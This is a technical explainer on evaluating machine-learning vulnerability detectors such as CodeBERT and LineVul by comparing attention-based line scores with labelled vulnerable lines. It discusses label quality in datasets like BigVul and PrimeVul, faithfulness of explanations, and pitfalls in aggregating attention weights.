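# Comparing attention scores with known vulnerable lines as a test of code models

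## What the comparison tests and the terms it needs

A vulnerability detector is a machine-learning model that takes source code, usually one function at a time, and predicts whether the code contains a security flaw. A prediction can be correct for reasons unrelated to the flaw, and counting correct predictions does not reveal when this happens. Researchers have therefore scored each line by how much it seems to have influenced the prediction, then checked whether the high-scoring lines are the labelled lines, the ones that a dataset marks as vulnerable.

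*Evaluating line-level localization ability of learning-based code vulnerability detection models* (Pintore, Piras and colleagues, 2025 preprint, published in *Machine Learning* in 2026) begins with a case of this kind. The function comes from BigVul, a collection of C and C++ functions from 348 open-source projects. A detector built on CodeBERT, a language model for code, classifies the function as vulnerable, in agreement with the dataset. However, the detector gives its highest scores to lines 3 and 5, while the dataset labels line 4 as the vulnerable one.

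Pintore and colleagues take this to mean that the prediction depends on lines without a flaw. But a one-line gap in either direction might also come from a crude scoring method, or from a label that marks only one line of a three-line flaw.

### Why a correct answer is weak evidence

A detector computes ŷ = f(φ(z); θ), where z is the text of the function, φ turns that text into numbers, θ is the parameters set by training, and ŷ is 1 for "vulnerable" and 0 for "not vulnerable". *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) reviewed 81 papers from leading security and software-engineering venues of 2020 to 2024 and found that 88% of them defined the task this way, with one yes-or-no answer per function. *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) describes a common approach, which is to fine-tune a pretrained code model such as CodeBERT or CodeT5 by continuing its training on functions labeled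 vulnerable or not vulnerable.

That label is the only training signal in fine-tuning, and it doesn't identify which lines are vulnerable. Any feature that separates the two groups of functions will reduce the training error, including a spurious cue, which is a feature that predicts the label in the data but has nothing to do with the flaw.

A detector can score well on such cues without any grasp of the flaw. Risse and colleagues showed this by training a simple classifier on word counts alone, ignoring the structure of the code. On BigVul it reached an F1 score of 0.86, compared with 0.96 for the best published detector. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of vulnerable functions that the detector finds; 1 is perfect.) On Devign, another popular dataset, the two scores were 0.62 and 0.68. On a third, DiverseVul, they were 0.11 and 0.48, so word counts are much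 less informative on some datasets. As Risse and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment doesn't show whether CodeBERT gets its score this way.

They also examined 151 functions that really were vulnerable, and in every one the flaw depended on something outside the function, such as whether a caller could pass in a zero. They conclude that spurious cues are the only plausible explanation for the high scores. That goes a little far, because some code is suspicious whatever the callers do, such as a copy into a buffer with no length check. A model could pick up on such code without having enough information to determine whether the function is vulnerable.

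Other evidence also suggests that models can rely on features other than the flaw. Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, retrained existing detectors on real-world code and found that F1 was about 54% lower on average than the published figures. They attributed the drop partly to models learning incidental features such as variable and function names. Several benchmarks pair a vulnerable function with its fixed version, and a model that relied on the flaw should give the two versions different answers. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) cites work that traced low scores on such pairs to models giving both versions the same answer.

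Pintore and colleagues suggest that one detector may have learned a spurious cue, treating `memcpy` itself as a sign of danger. In another BigVul function, the flaw on line 14 is a call to `strcpy`, which copies a string without checking that it fits. The detector's high scores fell on lines 1, 15 and 17 to 19, which include a call to `memcpy`, a different copying function. The detector had been trained on Devign, where `memcpy` occurs in 766 of 10,018 vulnerable functions and `strcpy` in only 36. But those counts cover only vulnerable functions, and `memcpy` would help predict the label only if it were rarer in harmless ones.

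The line also matters to developers in practice, because a function-level alarm leaves them to search the whole function for a bug of unknown kind, as Mirsky, Macon and colleagues point out in *VulChecker*. Fu and Tantithamthavorn (2022) report in *LineVul* that the labelled lines in BigVul make up a median of 7% of a vulnerable function. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Line-Level Vulnerability Localization* (2024) reports that false alarms and flaws of unclear origin already delay repairs. LineVul, the detector used in the example with lines 3, 4 and 5, ranks lines by attention so that an analyst knows where to look first, and the same scores also serve as evidence about the model.

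Some newer systems give more than a yes or no answer. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) has a language model report each suspected flaw with its root cause and the conditions that trigger it, then checks that explanation against evidence about the real defect. A fine-tuned CodeBERT gives no such explanation, and line scores are an attempt to extract one.

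### How a transformer encoder reaches a yes or no

CodeBERT is a transformer, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens. A token may be a whole word, a symbol or a piece of a word. The tokenizer keeps common words intact and breaks up rare ones, so a modest vocabulary can cover any name a programmer invents. Fu and Tantithamthavorn give the example of the function name `unPremulSkImageToPremul`, which the tokenizer splits into eight tokens: un, Prem, ul, Sk, Image, To, Prem, ul. A line of code therefore usually contains many tokens, and the line's score has to combine their scores.

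Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of 768 numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors pass through 12 layers, and each layer updates every vector using information from the others. In each layer, 12 heads move information between positions, working in parallel on 64 numbers each. The model therefore produces 144 tables of attention weights for a single function.

Within a head, every position gets three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query of position i with the key of every position j by taking their dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. A function called softmax then turns the results into shares:

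$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

The attention weight $a_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that position i gives to position j, and d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, 64 here. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced this form of attention, divides by the square root of d because plain dot products work less well when the vectors have many entries. Suppose there are three tokens and the scaled products for position i are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds the results, and the sum goes into the update for position i.

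The attention weights from one position always sum to 1. The attention a token receives is the total weight from all positions to that token, which can be large for one token and close to zero for another.

The yes-or-no prediction comes from the vector at one position. *CodeBERT* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) puts a special marker in front of the input and treats its vector after the last layer as a summary of the whole sequence. To build a detector, Fu and Tantithamthavorn add one linear layer, a weighted sum plus a constant, which converts the model's output into a probability. The function counts as vulnerable if the probability is above 0.5. Information from line 4 has to reach the marker's position through the mixing in the layers, possibly by way of tokens on other lines. This mixing makes attention weights a natural place to look for the lines that mattered, and is also one reason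 researchers disagree about what the weights show.

### Faithful scores and plausible scores

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In their example, a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend might be better off with no explanation than with a plausible one that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

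Under their guidelines, tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided labels, a rule that applies directly to line scores. Such labels record what the model should have done, so a faithful explanation of a bad decision should differ from them.

By that rule, overlap with labelled lines cannot show that a scoring method is faithful. Someone who tries five methods and keeps the one with the highest overlap has found the most plausible of the five. The comparison described here uses overlap for something else. It takes the faithfulness of the scores as given and judges the detector:

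- The scores show which lines the detector used.
- The labels show which lines matter.
- So if the two barely overlap, the detector used something other than the flaw.

Pintore and colleagues take low overlap as a sign that a model relies on spurious cues, and they measure the overlap with a metric they call Detection Alignment. They accept that a mismatch could also come from the explanation method, and suggest using existing tests of such methods to choose a good one. These tests are also unsettled because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect checks that make different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open problem.

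### Where the inference can break

The labels may be wrong. When Risse and colleagues re-examined 100 BigVul functions labelled vulnerable, they found a real vulnerability in 39. In the rest, the labelled lines mark some other edit, perhaps a formatting change, and a good detector does not need them.

Unfaithful scores cause a different problem, because then neither high nor low overlap is evidence about the detector. A method that favours any line with a function call will match many labelled lines, whatever the detector did.

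The overlap measure ignores how close the top-scoring lines are to the labelled line. If we keep only the top two lines in the opening example, the set {3, 5} shares nothing with {4}, so the overlap is zero, just as it would be if the top lines were 40 and 50. The overlap also depends on function length. With one labelled line among fifty, scores that carry no information about the flaw will produce a low figure, so a low figure means little until we compare it with what such scores would get.

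If all of that is in order, low overlap shows that the model relied on lines outside the labelled ones, but those lines may or may not be a spurious cue. Chakraborty and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, a detector correctly flags a function whose flaw lies in the `sprintf` calls on lines 6, 8 and 10, but it relies most on lines 2 and 3, which the researchers judge unrelated to the flaw. In the second, the flaw is on line 20 and the detector relies on lines 3, 7 and 19, which all handle data that line 20 then uses. Exact matching of line numbers gives zero overlap in both cases, even though the second detector seems to have found evidence that a human reviewer would want to see.

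### The procedure

Put in order, the whole test runs as follows.

1. Choose a trained detector and a set of vulnerable functions with labelled lines, preferably functions that the detector did not meet in training. Check a sample of the labels by hand.
2. Split each function into tokens and note which line each token belongs to. CodeBERT accepts 512 tokens at most, including its special markers, so the end of a long function may drop out, along with any labelled lines in it.
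3. Run the detector and record its answer. Decide in advance how to treat vulnerable functions that it misses.
4. Give every token a relevance score for that prediction, from the attention weights or from another attribution method (a procedure that assigns such scores).
5. Combine the token scores into one score per line, and rescale the line scores to run from 0 to 1.
6. Test the scores against the detector itself. If deleting the high-scoring lines leaves the prediction unchanged, the scores probably do not reflect the decision.
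7. Measure the overlap between the line scores and the labelled lines in each function, and average over the functions.
8. Work out the chance level, the overlap that uninformative scores would reach on the same functions.
9. Compare the two figures. Before putting a low or high result down to the detector, look for a cause in the labels, the scores and the measure.

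## Choosing the labels for vulnerable lines

The comparison needs a set of labelled lines for every vulnerable function. Most researchers use the lines that the security fix changed. Others mark lines by hand, apply a rule to the code, or use the lines reported by a static analyser, a program that looks for bugs without running the code. These methods can produce different labels for the same flaw even when nobody makes a mistake.

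### One missing check, several sets of labels

Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, use a short C function as their running example:

```c
1  int parse_record(const char *src, size_t n) {
2    char buf[64];
3    size_t len = read_len(src);
4    memcpy(buf, src + 4, len);
5    return handle(buf, n);
6  }
```

Line 3 reads a length from the input, so an attacker can choose it. The buffer holds 64 bytes, so a length of 65,535 makes line 4 write far past its end. The fix is one new line between lines 3 and 4: `if (len > sizeof(buf)) return -1;`.

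At least three sets of labels are defensible:

- {4}, because this is the statement that writes outside the buffer.
- {3, 4}, because the copy is dangerous only if an attacker controls the length, and the length comes from line 3.
- {2, 3, 4}, because a reviewer also needs the size of the buffer to see that the length can exceed it.

If a detector gives its highest score to line 3, that counts as a miss under the first set of labels and a hit under the other two.

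Labeling the lines changed by the fix gives yet another result, the empty set, because the fix changes none of the six existing lines. A developer could also have wrapped lines 4 and 5 in `if (len <= sizeof(buf)) { ... }`. A line-by-line comparison of the two versions would then report both lines as changed, since their indentation differs, and the label would be {4, 5}. The label can therefore depend on the developer's style even when the flaw is the same.

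### Lines that the fix changed

BigVul is the usual source of line labels. According to *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023), its builders started from a public database of known vulnerabilities and followed its links to the commits (recorded sets of code changes) that fixed them. Every function that a fix changed counts as vulnerable in its earlier version, and the other functions in the same files count as not vulnerable. The labelled lines are those that the fix deleted or modified.

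*Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction* (Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski, 2025) reports that this gives 188,636 C and C++ functions, of which 10,900 are vulnerable, with 44,603 labelled lines. The dataset can be this large because nobody has to read the code. The labels can also be exactly right. Fu and Tantithamthavorn show a BigVul function in which the labelled line, line 9, declares a variable with the wrong type, causing a write outside a buffer.

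The method works less well for flaws where the code lacks something, such as a check or a call that frees memory. In *Beyond the Diff*, Ouchebara and Dupont (2026) counted these in VulSpot, their new dataset with 15,932 vulnerable C and C++ functions. In 5,194 of the functions (32.6%), the fix adds code without deleting or modifying any existing statement. The usual method labels no lines in 4,248 of these. In the other 946, it labels lines only because of incidental changes such as new indentation, an added brace or an edited comment.

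Researchers often drop functions with empty labels, which changes the mix of flaws. In VulSpot, developers fixed 42.3% of memory leaks and 39.6% of null pointer dereferences by only adding code, compared with 18.5% of integer overflows. A comparison without these functions therefore provides less evidence about some of the most common flaws in C.

Even when a fix edits existing lines, those lines may be the wrong ones to label. In *SBVUL*, Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026) looked for the exploitable statements in 200 vulnerable functions, meaning the statements that perform the operation an attacker can exploit. They used a language model to propose statements from the vulnerability's description and the fix, and two of the researchers checked every proposal. The fixes had modified only 37% of the final 380 statements.

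In 113 of the 200 functions, the fix left every exploitable statement unchanged. In 58 of these the fix only inserted code, which leaves the label empty, and in the other 55 it changed existing lines but none of the exploitable ones. Those 55 are harder to notice than the empty labels because the dataset labels some of their lines. A detector that finds the exploitable statement in them gets no credit.

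Pinzger and colleagues revised the labels of only six functions when they checked the model's proposals. The proposals may have been good, but people who review a ready-made answer may also accept lines they would not have chosen themselves, which is a weakness of this check.

Ouchebara and Dupont try to repair empty labels automatically by looking for an existing statement that shares a variable with each group of inserted statements. In one of their examples, the fix adds a null pointer check, and the rule labels the existing `memcpy` that uses the pointer. For `parse_record`, the same approach would give {4}.

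Ouchebara and Dupont's rules find a location for 99.3% of the functions with empty labels, though not necessarily the right one. In 54.5% of these functions, the best match follows a specific pattern, such as a check and the use it protects. In 27.7% it relies only on a shared name, and in 7.6% the rules fall back on the nearest statement. Ouchebara and Dupont leave a manual audit of the rules to future work, so for now it would be safer to keep only the matches with a specific pattern.

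Changed lines are still good labels for some purposes. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes the trigger site, where the unsafe operation happens, from the patch site, where a developer has to change the code. It uses the patch site, labeled by whole file, because it is meant for defenders, who need to know what to repair. The trigger site seems better for testing what a detector relied on, because a detector can't give a high score to a missing check but can give one to the copy that the check should have guarded.

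### Changes unrelated to the flaw

A commit that fixes a vulnerability often contains unrelated edits. *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (2025) reports unrelated changes in 19% of the fixes inspected. Croft and colleagues give the example of a commit that replaces a constant with a named macro without changing the program's behaviour. BigVul would still label the old line as vulnerable.

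Many functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul differ from their fixed versions only in their comments, so none of their labelled lines could be the flaw. Al Debeyan and colleagues removed all comments from the dataset, then removed the vulnerable functions that no longer differed from their fixed versions. The number of vulnerable functions fell by 29%, from 10,900 to 7,716. They also acknowledge that the changed lines in the remaining functions may not be the root cause.

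A single line can also be too small a unit. C programmers often spread a long statement over several lines, and a fix may touch only one of them. *SecVulEval* (Ahmed, Shiri Harzevili and colleagues, 2025) therefore records whole statements. Its dataset has 10,998 vulnerable functions from 707 projects. To limit unrelated edits, it includes a function only if no other function in the same file was changed, or if the vulnerability's description or the commit message names the function.

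SecVulEval still takes its labels from the fix, which deletes about four statements and adds about six per function on average. The added statements don't exist in the vulnerable version, so a detector run on that version can't score them. Labeling statements solves the problem of fragments, but not the problem of flaws caused by missing code.

### How often the function is vulnerable at all

If a function isn't vulnerable, any lines labelled vulnerable in it are labelled wrongly. Three groups have read samples of functions labelled vulnerable and counted how many were labelled correctly. One of these groups, Ding, Fu and colleagues, also built PrimeVul, a dataset meant to have more accurate labels (*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, 2024).

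| Dataset | Croft and colleagues | Risse and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 54% | 39% | 25% |
| Devign | 80% | 47% | 24% |
| DiverseVul | – | 65% | 60% |
| D2A | 29% | – | – |
| SVEN | – | – | 94% |
| PrimeVul | – | – | 86% and 92% |
| Juliet (synthetic) | 100% | – | – |

Croft and colleagues read 70 functions per dataset, Risse and colleagues 100, and Ding and colleagues 50. The last column's figures for BigVul and DiverseVul come from an earlier audit that Ding and colleagues cite. Samples of this size have a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, so chance alone can't explain the range of 24% to 80% for Devign.

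Much of the gap probably comes from what each group counted as correct. Croft and colleagues asked whether the changed lines had a functional connection to the reported vulnerability, and they tentatively accepted ambiguous cases, such as a function that calls vulnerable code. Risse and colleagues accepted only the function that was the source of the flaw. They also suggest that Croft and colleagues included functions labelled safe, which are easier to label correctly, but the earlier paper restricts its audit to functions labelled vulnerable.

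Devign's labels can be wrong even though experts helped make them. *Investigating Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2024) calls the labels high quality because three security experts spent about 600 hours on them. But the experts judged commits, and the builders then labelled as vulnerable every function that an accepted commit had changed. Ding and colleagues found that many of the accepted commits fix no vulnerability. Devign also has no line labels, so anyone who uses it for the comparison has to add them.

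Risse and colleagues attribute 48% of the wrong labels in BigVul to changes required by a fix elsewhere. For example, fixing an overflow may mean passing the buffer's size to a function as a new argument, which requires changing every function that calls it. Another 31% came from unrelated edits, and 21% from commits that the dataset's builders mistook for security fixes. Croft and colleagues attribute 47% of the errors in their own sample to wrongly identified fixes, especially in the Chromium browser project, which supplies 36% of BigVul's vulnerable functions.

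PrimeVul uses two stricter rules. The first labels a function vulnerable only if the security commit changed it and no other function. The second requires the official description of the vulnerability to name the function, or to name its file when the commit changed no other function there. The first rule gave 86% correct labels and the second 92%. PrimeVul's builders measured this accuracy themselves, though they used the same procedure on the other datasets they audited.

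PrimeVul labels 6,968 whole functions as vulnerable. Better function labels don't fix the line labels, since the 200 functions in which Pinzger and colleagues found so many untouched exploitable statements came from PrimeVul.

The auditors themselves often disagreed. The two researchers in the study by Risse and colleagues gave the same answer for 82% of functions before they discussed the rest. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for agreement by chance:

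$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both people labeled independently, each at their own usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Risse and colleagues report a kappa of 0.64, which implies a chance agreement of about 50%, since (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. Croft and colleagues report a kappa of 0.627.

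Both figures concern whether a function is vulnerable. Agreement about which lines are vulnerable is likely to be lower, because when two people agree that `parse_record` is vulnerable, one may still choose {4} and the other {3, 4}.

### Flaws that reach outside the function

Some correct labels point to code that is harmless unless something elsewhere goes wrong. Line 4 of `parse_record` would be safe if `read_len` never returned more than 64, so a developer could have fixed the bug in `read_len` instead. The labelled line would then be in `read_len`, even though the overflow happens in `parse_record`.

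Risse and colleagues summarise a study by Li and colleagues, in which they found the fix and the trigger in different functions for about a quarter of the vulnerabilities they examined. Pinzger and colleagues had to replace four of their functions because the flaw was a missing statement whose effect appeared only in other functions. In such cases, no lines inside the function are satisfactory labels.

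Risse and colleagues also recorded what information was missing from the 151 vulnerable functions they had confirmed, all of which depended on outside context. In 43% to 52% of cases, depending on the dataset, the missing information was the behaviour of another function, and in 40% to 47% it was the arguments that callers pass in. The rest involved global variables, type definitions and the system on which the program runs. The two researchers agreed in 98% of cases on whether a function needed outside context, so this finding is much less open to dispute than the labels.

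A high score on line 4 of `parse_record` would therefore show that a detector used the right part of the function, but not that it had proved the function vulnerable.

### Labels made by hand

Hand labelling lets researchers choose which lines to mark by their role in the flaw. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Deep Learning Models Learn the Vulnerable Patterns for Vulnerability Detection?*, did this for Juliet, a collection of synthetic Java programs written to contain known flaws. Their version, Juliet+, marks up to two kinds of line in a vulnerable program: the source, where a variable gets its dangerous value, and the sink, where the program uses that value unsafely. In safe programs, it marks the lines that make them safe.

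One of their examples is an overflow in a variable of type `byte`, which in Java holds values from −128 to 127. Line 30, the source, sets `data` to the maximum, 127. Line 33, the sink, adds 1 and stores the result as a byte, which gives −128.

Juliet contains two repaired versions of the same program. In the first, line 51 sets `data` to 2, so the addition that follows is harmless. In the second, `data` keeps its maximum value, but line 69 checks `if (data < Byte.MAX_VALUE)` before the addition. Juliet+ marks lines 51 and 69 as fixed lines. The addition has the same text in the flawed version and both repairs, so whether it is a flaw depends on the lines around it, which is a good reason to label the source as well as the sink.

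Yan and colleagues redid the labels because some of Juliet's own marks were wrong, and because Juliet left out the repaired lines and any vulnerable lines outside a program's main file. They labelled lines only in the test set, about a quarter of the 29,990 programs that remained after they removed duplicates.

Yan and colleagues concede that the flaws in Juliet are far simpler than real ones. Juliet also marks its flaws in the source code. The vulnerable method is called `bad`, the repaired ones have names like `goodG2B`, and comments reading "POTENTIAL FLAW" or "FIX" appear next to the relevant lines. Yan and colleagues feed their models a processed form of the code, but a detector that reads the raw text could identify the vulnerable code from the names and comments.

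Datasets with hand-checked labels for real code are smaller. SVEN, the most accurate of the real-world datasets in the table, includes line labels but has only 417 vulnerable C and C++ functions. The dataset from Pinzger and colleagues has only 200 functions, but its labels come closest to what the comparison needs.

### Labels from a rule

A rule can label lines in any function, without a fix or a human reader. Steenhoek, Sharmin and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?*, use potentially vulnerable statements, or PVS. A PVS is a statement of a kind that can cause a flaw, whether or not it does so in this function. Their list covers:

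- calls that allocate memory, such as `malloc`, which can lead to leaks
- calls to `free`, which can lead to a second release or to use of memory after its release
- calls such as `strcpy` and `sprintf`, and any array access, which can overflow a buffer
- any use of a pointer to reach data, which can fail if the pointer is null
- addition, subtraction and multiplication, which can overflow
- division and remainder, which can divide by zero

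The list is broad, and most of what it matches is harmless. By their count, vulnerable functions in BigVul contain 146 PVS on average and non-vulnerable ones contain 50, though part of that difference may be because the vulnerable functions are longer. In D2A the averages are almost the same, at 111.1 and 111.4.

The list also omits `memcpy`, so line 4 of `parse_record` qualifies only because of the addition in `src + 4`. A missing permission check would go unlabeled unless the unprotected statement happened to match the list. Steenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can include harmless statements and miss harmful ones.

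PVS labels therefore suit a more modest test of whether the detector attends to the kinds of operation that can go wrong. A detector that reacts to every `strcpy`, safe or unsafe, could match the labels well.

### Paths from a static analyser

The fourth source is meant to show how a flaw comes about. *D2A* (2021) describes a dataset of more than 1.3 million examples from six large programs. To build it, researchers ran Infer, a static analyser, on each program before and after commits that seemed to fix bugs. They treated a warning as a real bug if it disappeared after the commit, and as a false alarm if it remained.

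With each warning, Infer reports a path, which is a sequence of statements that leads to the error. Steenhoek and colleagues use the lines on this path as labels. For `parse_record`, a path would probably run from line 3 to line 4, if Infer raised a warning at all. A path is closer to an explanation of the flaw than a list of suspicious operations is, and it doesn't depend on which lines the developer edited.

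The weakness of these labels is that the warnings behind them may be false. *D2A* reports that comparing the two versions gives much better labels than the analyser alone, but Croft and colleagues judged only 29% of the labels they sampled to be correct. Both findings can be true because the analyser alone produces so many false alarms. Over 97% of the warnings belonged to the analyser's least reliable class, and many of the commits weren't security fixes. For example, a commit message may contain the word "memory" but have nothing to do with unsafe memory use.

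Several paths can also run through the same function. Steenhoek and colleagues found an average of 5.29 overlapping paths per program and counted each as a separate bug, so a detector that focuses on one path will appear to miss part of the others.

### Checks before using a dataset

1. Write down which lines should count: the unsafe operation, the origin of the dangerous value, or the place of the repair. Do this before looking at any scores, because otherwise it's easy to settle on the definition that gives the preferred result.
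2. Count the functions with no labelled line, and report whether they were dropped or relabelled. If a rule supplied the new labels, keep the weaker matches separate.
3. Remove comments and differences in spacing, compare the two versions of each function again, and discard the pairs that have become identical. In synthetic data, also replace names that reveal the answer.
4. Have two people label a sample independently, without seeing the detector's scores or each other's answers. Report their agreement on functions and on lines separately. Risse and colleagues needed more than 150 hours for 300 functions, so a sample of 50 might take about 25 hours.
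5. Look for copies of test functions in the training data. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul were exact copies of training functions. When Ouchebara and Dupont split VulSpot at random, 57% of the vulnerable test functions had a near-duplicate in the training set, often their own fixed version.
6. Confirm that the labelled lines fall within the part of the function that the detector reads.
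7. Repeat the comparison with a second defensible set of labels, such as {3, 4} in place of {4}. If the ranking of two detectors changes, the difference between them depends on the definition of a vulnerable line.

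## Turning attention weights into line scores

A detector built on CodeBERT produces 144 tables of attention weights for each function, but the comparison needs one score per source line. The usual way to convert the weights is as follows.

1. Run the detector on the function, and have it return its attention weights along with its answer.
2. Choose one or more layers.
3. Choose one or more heads in those layers. Most researchers use all of them.
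4. For each token, add up the attention it receives from every position, over all the chosen heads.
5. Discard the totals of the special tokens, which mark the start and end of the input or fill unused space.
6. Assign every remaining token to a source line, with newline characters as the boundaries.
7. Combine the token totals on each line into a line score, usually by adding them.
8. Rescale the line scores to run from 0 to 1.

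If $a^{(h)}_{ij}$ is the weight that position i gives to position j in head h, steps 4 and 7 are

$$r_j = \sum_h \sum_i a^{(h)}_{ij}, \qquad s_l = \sum_{j \in T_l} r_j$$

Here $r_j$ is the attention that token j receives, $T_l$ is the set of tokens on line l, and $s_l$ is the score of the line. In Python, with the PyTorch library, the core of the calculation is short:

```python
A = attentions[layer][0]      # heads x positions x positions
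A = A[:, is_real, :]          # drop the rows of filler positions
r = A.sum(dim=(0, 1))         # attention received, one value per token
r[is_special] = 0
s = torch.stack([r[line_of == l].sum() for l in range(n_lines)])
s = s / s.max()
```

Most of these steps involve a choice that can change which line comes out on top. Step 4 is also easy to get wrong.

### Attention received and attention given

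Suppose a function has four tokens, with tokens 1 and 2 on line A and tokens 3 and 4 on line B. One head produces these weights:

| | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | Given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 |
| From 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1 |
| From 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| From 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Received | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.6 | |

Adding up each column gives the attention that token receives. Line A scores 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 and line B scores 2.3 + 0.6 = 2.9. Line B ranks first because token 3 has the largest weight in all four rows.

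Adding across a token's row gives the total attention that token gives, which is always 1. A line's score is then its number of tokens, whatever the detector has learned. Both lines score 2, and a line with five tokens would score 5.

The two sums differ by a single index in the code. If every token has the same total before step 5, the program has added across the rows by mistake.

Pintore and colleagues define $A_{i,j}$ as the attention that token i puts on token j. Their printed formula for the attention-based score of token i sums $A_{i,j}$ over j and over the heads. Taken literally, this gives every token in a 12-head layer a score of 12, so a line's rescaled score would depend only on how many tokens it has. The formula is the same in the preprint and the journal version.

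Pintore and colleagues' results can't have come from the formula as printed. Each row of attention weights sums to 1 in every layer, so the formula would give the same line scores, and the same Detection Alignment, for the first layer as for the last. But they report 0.1241 for the first layer and 0.0938 for the last with CodeBERT trained on BigVul, and the two figures differ for all eight detectors. Most likely the code adds down the columns and the printed formula has its indices swapped. The code may instead remove the weights given to special tokens and then add across the rows, in which case the score would measure how little attention a token gives to them. Anyone reusing the metric should check the released code, not the formula, for the direction of the sum.

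Another option is to use a single row. Stein, Wayne and colleagues (2025) do this in *Where's the Bug?* to locate bugs of all kinds. They add an attention layer to a language model whose parameters stay fixed, and train that layer to tell buggy code from clean code without line labels. The prediction comes from the vector at the last token, so they take only the weights in that token's row, average them over the heads and add them up for each line. If token 4 in the table were the last token, line A would get 0.2 and line B 0.8.

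This choice is sensible because no other row in that layer feeds into the answer. In CodeBERT, the corresponding row belongs to the special marker at the start of the input. However, Stein and colleagues take their weights from a layer they trained themselves. These weights show which tokens that layer drew on, and a fine-tuned detector may rely on different ones.

Detectors built on CodeBERT often take inputs of a fixed length, 512 positions, and pad shorter functions with filler tokens. A mask prevents any position from giving weight to the filler, but in the usual implementation each filler position still has its own row of weights that sums to 1. With a function of 100 tokens and two markers, 410 of the 512 rows belong to filler. A program that adds up every row would take 80% of its total from positions that contain no code and don't affect the prediction. The second line of the code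 above removes the filler rows.

### First layer, last layer or all layers

In the first layer, each vector still encodes only one token and its position, so a weight on token 3 applies to that token alone. By the later layers, the vector at that position also contains information from other tokens, possibly on other lines. First-layer weights, however, don't reflect the processing in the 11 layers that follow.

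Pintore and colleagues include the last layer because later layers in many networks hold information more specific to the predicted class. But a detector built on CodeBERT makes its prediction from the marker's vector alone, so in the last layer only the marker's row can affect the prediction. The other rows update vectors that the detector never uses again. For a function of 300 tokens, step 4 would add up 302 rows when only one affects the prediction. It would be better to use the marker's row by itself.

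Adding up attention across all 12 layers avoids choosing one, but it counts every layer equally. It also doesn't track how information moves from one layer to the next. If a token on line 4 affects the answer through a token on line 7, both lines' scores go up, in proportions that have no clear meaning.

Pintore and colleagues found that last-layer attention overlapped less with the labelled lines than first-layer attention did in seven of their eight detectors. They suggest that the first layer's attention captures more meaningful patterns. The result doesn't establish that, because overlap with labels tests plausibility, not faithfulness. And if their program added up all the rows, the last-layer figures for CodeBERT and LineVul mostly describe weights that had no effect on the prediction.

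### How LineVul scores lines

Fu and Tantithamthavorn score lines only in functions that LineVul has predicted to be vulnerable. According to their paper, they summarise the attention scores from all 12 encoder blocks (layers) into one score per token. They then split the tokens into lines at the newline character, combine the scores on each line and rank the lines from highest to lowest. *LocVul*, by Kalouptsoglou, Siavvas and colleagues, describes the line score as a sum. Fu and Tantithamthavorn don't explain whether a token's score adds up the attention it receives or the attention it gives.

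Pintore and colleagues state that LineVul uses the first layer, which conflicts with the description of 12 blocks. Code built on LineVul's released scoring functions supports their claim. It selects the first layer, loops over that layer's 12 heads, sums the columns of each table and sets the totals for the start and end markers to zero. A LineVul line score is therefore the attention that the line's tokens receive in the first layer.

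The confusion may come from the number 12, because CodeBERT has 12 layers and 12 heads in each layer. In that code, the variable for a single head's weights is called `layer_attention`. The model file in the *LineVul Replication Package* has "12heads" in its name.

The code does two other things that the paper doesn't mention. It adds up all the rows, including filler, so for a short function most of the score comes from filler positions. It also turns tab characters into newlines before it splits the function, so a tab in the middle of a line can cut that line in two. Both could change a ranking, so anyone who compares a new method with LineVul should run the released code rather than rebuild the procedure from the paper.

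### Looking at one head at a time

Summing the attention weights from a layer's 12 heads ranks the lines in the same order as averaging them, because each sum is 12 times the average. With either method, one head's focus on a single line can be hidden in the combined scores if the other 11 heads don't focus on one line.

Steenhoek and colleagues avoid this by scoring each head separately. For each function, they count the labelled tokens and call the number k. They then collect the tokens connected by the head's largest weights until they have k, and compare this set with the labelled one. They reason that a large weight between two tokens shows that the model has learned a connection between them, so the weight counts as evidence if either token is part of the flaw.

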